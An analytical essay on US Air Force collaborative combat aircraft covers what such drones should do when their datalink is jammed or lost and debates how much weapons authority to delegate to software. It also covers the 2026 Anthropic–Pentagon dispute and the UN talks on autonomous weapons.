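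There are serious arguments for fielding CCAs faster. If a war started next year, CCAs still waiting for tests couldn't protect anyone, and pilots might die on missions that an uncrewed jet could have flown. The armed services also run their own tests, so testing continues even with a smaller Pentagon office. And squadrons find problems that testers miss, especially with maintenance, radios and cockpit controls.

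That argument is strongest for faults that pilots will notice and report within days, such as a CCA that drifts out of formation. It is much weaker for mistakes in identifying targets. After a year of flying with CCAs, a squadron will know how well they hold formation, but may never have seen one meet an airliner with a broken transponder.

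## What happens when the link is lost, and should more be delegated?

A CCA can follow a pilot's decision only if the decision reaches it. The Air Force's promise about weapon release therefore depends on a datalink, which the enemy will try hard to break in a major war. Andrew Metrick of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said American forces should assume that in places "our communications are going to break and fail", as Losey (2023) reported in *Military must train to fight when communications break down*.

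Consent requires a two-way link. The CCA has to send the pilot its evidence about the target, and the pilot has to send back an approval. If only the CCA's transmissions fail, the pilot can still approve a shot, but without seeing that evidence.

Radio signals weaken with the square of distance. If a CCA is 100 miles ahead of its pilot and 20 miles from an enemy jammer of equal power, the jamming arrives 25 times as strong as the pilot's signal. Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency can offset much of the jammer's advantage, but that advantage grows as the CCA flies closer to the enemy. Terrain and the curve of the Earth can also block the signal. Two jets at 40,000 feet can have a line of sight to each other over more than 500 miles, but if one dives into a valley, it may lose the link immediately.

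Pilots may also cut the link themselves, because every transmission gives the enemy a chance to locate an F-22 that is otherwise hard to find on radar. During radio silence, a CCA could listen without replying, so the pilot could still cancel an attack with one short message.

Satellite links can get around some of these problems. A pilot in a parked F-35 used a tablet to send manoeuvres and new coordinates to an MQ-20 in flight, over a link that didn't need line of sight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *GA-ASI, US Air Force demonstrate advanced crewed-uncrewed teaming* describes a link through a large network of low-orbit satellites, meant to keep working when an enemy jams older ones. A large network gives an enemy more to jam, but it doesn't help a pilot who needs to avoid transmitting.

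The other approach is to make CCAs less dependent on the link. The Strategist's *New USAF focuses* predicts that CCAs will process more sensor data on board, which would reduce radio traffic and let each pilot manage more aircraft. It also quotes Col. Larry Fenner, who commands the Air Force's electronic warfare wing: "If we lose in the spectrum, we lose the fight in the air".

### Six instructions for a cut-off aircraft

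Someone has to decide before take-off what a CCA will do if it loses contact with its operator. The main options are listed below, starting with those that leave the fewest decisions about weapons to the software.

| Instruction | Who chooses any target | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Go home | No attack | Friendly forces may mistake the silent jet for an enemy |
| Hold in a safe area | No attack | It runs low on fuel or the enemy finds it |
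| Continue unarmed tasks | No attack | It jams or misleads its own side |
| Defend itself | Software | It treats a friendly or neutral aircraft as an attacker |
| Finish an approved attack | The operator, before the link failed | The situation changes and nobody can cancel |
| Seek new targets | Software | No human has judged the target at all |

Ordinary drones routinely fly home when they lose their link. AAIB's *Tekever AR5 Evolution Mk 2, G-TEKV* (2023), a British accident report, describes a surveillance drone that lost its satellite link, switched to its return mode and followed a preset route inside the airspace reserved for it. About two minutes later, a backup link connected and the crew regained control.

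The return would be harder for a CCA, because jamming may also affect its satellite navigation and because it would approach friendly air defences without being able to communicate with them. In 2003, a Patriot shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base with a faulty transponder. Planners could give CCAs that have lost their link a return corridor, as they do for crewed aircraft, but the crew of every missile battery along it would need to know about it.

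Holding for a few minutes would have been enough in the Tekever case, and it keeps the CCA available if the link comes back. Continuing reconnaissance is fairly safe too, as long as the aircraft stays within its area. Jamming without supervision is riskier, because the CCA might block the signals its own side uses to reach it.

Self-defence is harder to reconcile with US policy. Directive 3000.09 exempts weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles only if an operator can stop an engagement, which is impossible without a link. An aircraft built to shoot in self-defence after losing contact should therefore need both senior reviews, even though the same behaviour might be exempt with a working link.

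A CCA that loses its link could, however, finish an approved attack on a target an operator had already selected and still count as a semi-autonomous weapon. The 2012 version of the directive required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, if they lost communications, not engage any target an operator hadn't already selected. The current definition of a semi-autonomous weapon leads to the same result.

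The approval gets less reliable with time, however. One minute after the CCA loses track of a jet flying ten miles a minute, the jet could be anywhere in a circle of more than 300 square miles. A sensible rule would let an approval outlast the link only while the CCA keeps an unbroken track of the target.

The Air Force's statement that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" seems to bar a CCA that has lost its link from seeking new targets. Read literally, it also rules out armed self-defence. It leaves unclear whether the aircraft may finish an attack that was already approved. Shield AI's Bradley promised software that keeps working when the datalink fails, but such software can fly the aircraft and scout without being authorised to fire.

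None of these statements specifies which instruction the production jets will follow, how long they will wait before treating the link as lost, or who may change the setting. The Air Force has good reason to keep some of that secret. If an enemy knew that CCAs returned to base after 60 seconds without a signal, it could send them away by jamming the link for slightly longer than that. But the Air Force could publish the principle that a cut-off CCA may not choose a new target, since an enemy would gain little from knowing it.

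### The case for delegating more

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argues for delegating more mainly because of speed. In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he imagines having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, when a human operator may not be able to tell what they are aiming at. He also asks who could object to a laser that automatically shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. He says the military is working on procedures that would allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk.

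Both of his examples are defensive and involve uncrewed targets, so they are weaker support for letting a CCA attack a crewed fighter 40 miles away. If two jets fly toward each other at ten miles a minute each, the distance between them shrinks by two miles during a six-second check by the pilot. There is usually time for that check at the start of a long-range fight, but there may not be once missiles are in the air, so the argument from speed is strongest for self-defence.

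The argument from numbers is about China. The U.S. Air Force's program briefing *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* lists "Numerical Superiority" and "Area Denial" under the question "Why CCA?" The Mitchell Institute's *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2022) argues that 30 years of cuts have left the United States with a force that would lose, and that a war in the Pacific requires a larger one. This argument supports buying more aircraft, but it does not by itself justify giving them more authority.

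Jamming gives commanders a reason to delegate more. If the enemy cuts off ten of 40 CCAs and all ten hold fire, it has taken a quarter of the force out of the fight without hitting anything. A commander who is already outnumbered will want those ten to keep fighting. But if they do, the enemy can use jamming to choose where and when the CCAs fight unsupervised, and it could send decoys there. Permission to fire without a link is an advantage only if the software can cope with such tricks by itself, and the Air Force has published no tests showing that it can.

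The best combat evidence that autonomy helps against jamming comes from Ukraine. On many small attack drones, an operator picks a target on a screen and software steers the drone through the last part of its flight, where jamming is often worst. Kateryna Bondar, in a 2025 study for CSIS, estimated that this raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Such figures come from people close to the programs, but an effect that large is hard to dismiss. The Ukrainian and Russian armies also use a simpler solution, controlling drones through a long fibre-optic cable, but this wouldn't work for a jet because it can't trail a cable.

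An AIM-120 also steers itself to a target that a person chose, so air forces already have much of what these drones gained. The Ukrainian results are therefore good evidence for letting a CCA finish an approved attack, but they offer little evidence on whether it should be allowed to find new targets.

There is less evidence on drones that choose their own targets. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia has used an autonomous attack drone, the V2U, since February 2025. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets with no operator involved, according to Just Security. A 2021 United Nations report described possible autonomous attacks in Libya by the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, though its manufacturer disputes this. Even if both accounts are right, neither shows how often the drones chose the wrong target.

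Israel's Harpy is an older and more encouraging example. Since the early 1990s, it has searched for enemy radars and dived into them. It works without an operator because air defence radars emit a distinctive signal that hardly anything civilian sends out. Fighters avoid emitting signals that the enemy could identify so easily.

Supporters of delegation also argue that rivals won't hold back. Michael wants the United States to give drone swarms more autonomy to compete with countries such as China. China does seem to be developing collaborative combat aircraft. In November 2025 its air force released video of a GJ-11 stealth drone flying with a J-20 fighter, and the two-seat version of the J-20 has room for someone to direct drones. But this evidence doesn't show who approves a shot or what a GJ-11 does when it loses its link.

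China's diplomatic statements are only slightly more informative. In 2018 China told the United Nations that it supported banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. But its definition was narrow. Among other conditions, a weapon had to be impossible to stop once started, so an armed wingman with a working off switch would not count. This leaves China room to delegate, but it isn't evidence that China has done so. A rival's decision to delegate is a reason to copy it only if delegation wins fights, and Chinese software that often shot at the wrong aircraft would hit China's own aircraft too.

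The Pentagon is reorganizing to use far more uncrewed weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, and an internal memo sets October 1, 2027 as its start date (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's approved mission is to build and sustain uncrewed forces quickly and cheaply, but it doesn't mention who may authorize an attack. It isn't yet clear whether the command will have any say over CCAs.

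### The case against, tested in the air

Most objections to autonomous weapons were written with ground wars in mind. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warns that such weapons would put civilians in grave danger. On the ground, a machine may have to distinguish a combatant from a civilian or recognize that a soldier is surrendering. In the air there are no crowds, most civilian aircraft broadcast their identity, and few deliberately fly through a battle.

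But one mistake can kill many people. On January 8, 2020, an Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. By Iran's account, the unit's equipment was badly misaligned, so the airliner seemed to come from the wrong direction. The operator reported a threat, but the message never reached the command centre, and the operator fired without approval.

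In this incident, the link was lost and a shot was then fired at a target that nobody else had checked. This is strong evidence for keeping a second judgement, preferably from someone with better information. It is also evidence against relying on people to follow the rule, because the operator was supposed to wait. A release interlock that required a valid approval would have prevented the launch.

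Friendly aircraft are probably at greater risk than airliners, since they fly in the middle of the battle and may switch off their signals to hide. A CCA that has lost its link also stops receiving information from others about where friendly aircraft are. Even if its classifier were as accurate as before, more of its mistakes would be fatal because nobody could correct them.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in an interview clip that WBUR (2026) broadcast that AI models have "a basic unpredictability" that nobody has solved. His experience may not carry over to CCAs, because Anthropic makes large general-purpose models and the software that flies a CCA is more specialised. The weak results for software that tries to recognise unfamiliar radar targets are more direct evidence of unreliability.

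Another fear is that machines could start or widen a war by reacting to each other. Paul Scharre has called this a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs helped drive stock prices down within minutes. In a RAND wargame published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. A game with a few teams can show how this might happen, but not how likely it is.

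Escalation between two aircraft matters far more in the tense weeks before a war than during one, when both sides are already shooting. In March 2023, two Russian Su-27s harassed an American MQ-9 over the Black Sea, dumping fuel on it, and one of them hit its propeller. The crew brought the damaged drone down in the water, and neither country fired. If the MQ-9 had been an armed CCA with permission to defend itself, its software would have had to decide whether dumping fuel was an attack. A government would surely want a person to make that decision, and during a crisis the safest lost-link instruction is probably to return to base.

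Human Rights Watch also objects that autonomous weapons weaken accountability. If a CCA attacks after losing its link, it is harder to hold anyone responsible because no pilot approved the target. Air forces could partly address this by recording which officer chose the lost-link setting for each mission. But that officer would be answerable for accepting a general risk, not for deciding to attack a particular aircraft.

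The moral objection to delegation applies even if software would choose targets more accurately than a person. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called weapons that can target and attack people by themselves "morally repugnant and politically unacceptable". Christof Heyns, then a UN expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a machine with no morality or mortality shouldn't have power over life and death. On this view, an enemy pilot is owed a decision by another person.

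Air combat is a difficult case for this objection. A pilot who fires at a symbol 40 miles away doesn't know who is in the other cockpit and rarely thinks about them for long. Either that is enough to meet the objection, in which case the standard is very low, or the objection also counts against much of crewed air combat. Someone who cares mostly about the number of deaths would add that requiring a human decision could be wrong if it led to more mistakes. The objection still supports a useful distinction between targets, because it doesn't apply to missiles or drones.

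### Positions in between

Few people in this debate want to delegate everything or nothing. Michael would grade autonomy by risk, and Human Rights Watch accepts that an exception for defending against sudden attacks by objects may be legitimate. Both could probably accept a CCA that shot down missiles aimed at an F-22, even without a link. The danger, as with the directive's exemptions, is that "defence" expands to include attacking crewed fighters.

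A second compromise would let a CCA choose only uncrewed targets. This answers the moral objection and makes most mistakes much less harmful, but the software has to detect whether anyone is aboard. That is fairly easy with a cruise missile, which is small and flies in a distinctive way, but much harder with a large combat drone. China has turned some of its old J-6 fighters into drones, and on radar one of those could look just like a crewed J-6.

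The third option is to limit the area and the time. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed such limits in 2021, along with limits on target types and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It also wanted humans to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off. A CCA that has lost its link can't meet that requirement, so the other limits would have to be much tighter.

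How tight they need to be depends on what the pilot could see when the link failed. If the pilot's picture extended 30 miles beyond the edge of the permitted area, and nothing nearby flies faster than ten miles a minute, no aircraft from outside that picture could enter for three minutes:

longest permission = distance seen beyond the area ÷ fastest likely speed

The pilot has at least had a chance to see every aircraft that the CCA might meet in those three minutes, and to mark the ones it mustn't attack. Twenty minutes would require a clear picture for 200 miles in every direction. The formula fails if an aircraft takes off inside the area, or if a stealthy or low-flying one was already there unseen. It also assumes that the CCA can tell the marked aircraft from the others. Still, the formula gives commanders a reason to prefer one time limit over another.

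These limits work best together. A CCA that may fire only at missiles and small drones, over the ocean, for three minutes after losing contact is much less risky than one that may hunt fighters until it runs out of fuel. The case for delegating more than this depends on identification results that the Air Force hasn't published.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 an argument over who sets such limits became public. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

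Anthropic's position on weapons was narrower than many reports implied. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called the partly autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital and accepted that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" and that the necessary safeguards don't exist yet. He said the Pentagon hadn't accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on reliability.

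Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in using AI for autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to ClickOrlando's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways* (2026). Anthropic replied that the latest contract language had made "virtually no progress" on preventing that use. On February 27, Hegseth demanded access "for every LAWFUL purpose", as Common Dreams reported, and ordered the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which cut it off from defence work.

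Michael later said that Anthropic had offered exceptions for the hypersonic missile and for a drone swarm, but that he couldn't predict every use over the next 20 years and negotiate each one. Anthropic disputes parts of his account. Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to SecurityWeek.

The courts have split. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In September a Washington appeals court upheld a parallel one 2–1. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge wrote that a company's open enforcement of its own restrictions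 isn't the kind of risk the law was meant to address.

Claude isn't one of the mission autonomy products that the Air Force has named for its CCAs, so the dispute doesn't directly affect those aircraft. But "any lawful use" is a loose limit, because no American law forbids autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch argues that a January 2026 Pentagon memo on AI apparently dropped the requirement for appropriate human judgment. That seems doubtful, because Just Security still described the requirement as current policy in July.

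A CCA supplier that tried to copy Anthropic would have little leverage, because six companies are competing to supply mission software and the Air Force could replace one that refused to build a feature. This competition protects elected governments from having a contractor decide how they fight. It also means that any limits on a CCA will have to come from the Pentagon and Congress.

### The talks in Geneva

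International rules are further away. In Geneva on November 21, 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, but left open whether it would be legally binding.

Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Russia did the most to weaken the result, and its objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings. The United States has long preferred voluntary commitments. In 2021 it suggested using the talks to write a common "code of conduct", which won little support, according to Human Rights Watch.

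Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement to hold more talks a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

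The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. An accord in 2028 could come before the first CCAs enter service, but the United States and Russia would both have to accept it, and they are unlikely to accept one that stops them from flying the aircraft they are building.

Some observers want to move the talks outside the UN framework. Countries did that with landmines in the 1990s and produced a strong treaty, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons wouldn't bind the US Air Force. But if Australia joined, the treaty might limit what an American pilot could order an MQ-28 borrowed from Australia to do.
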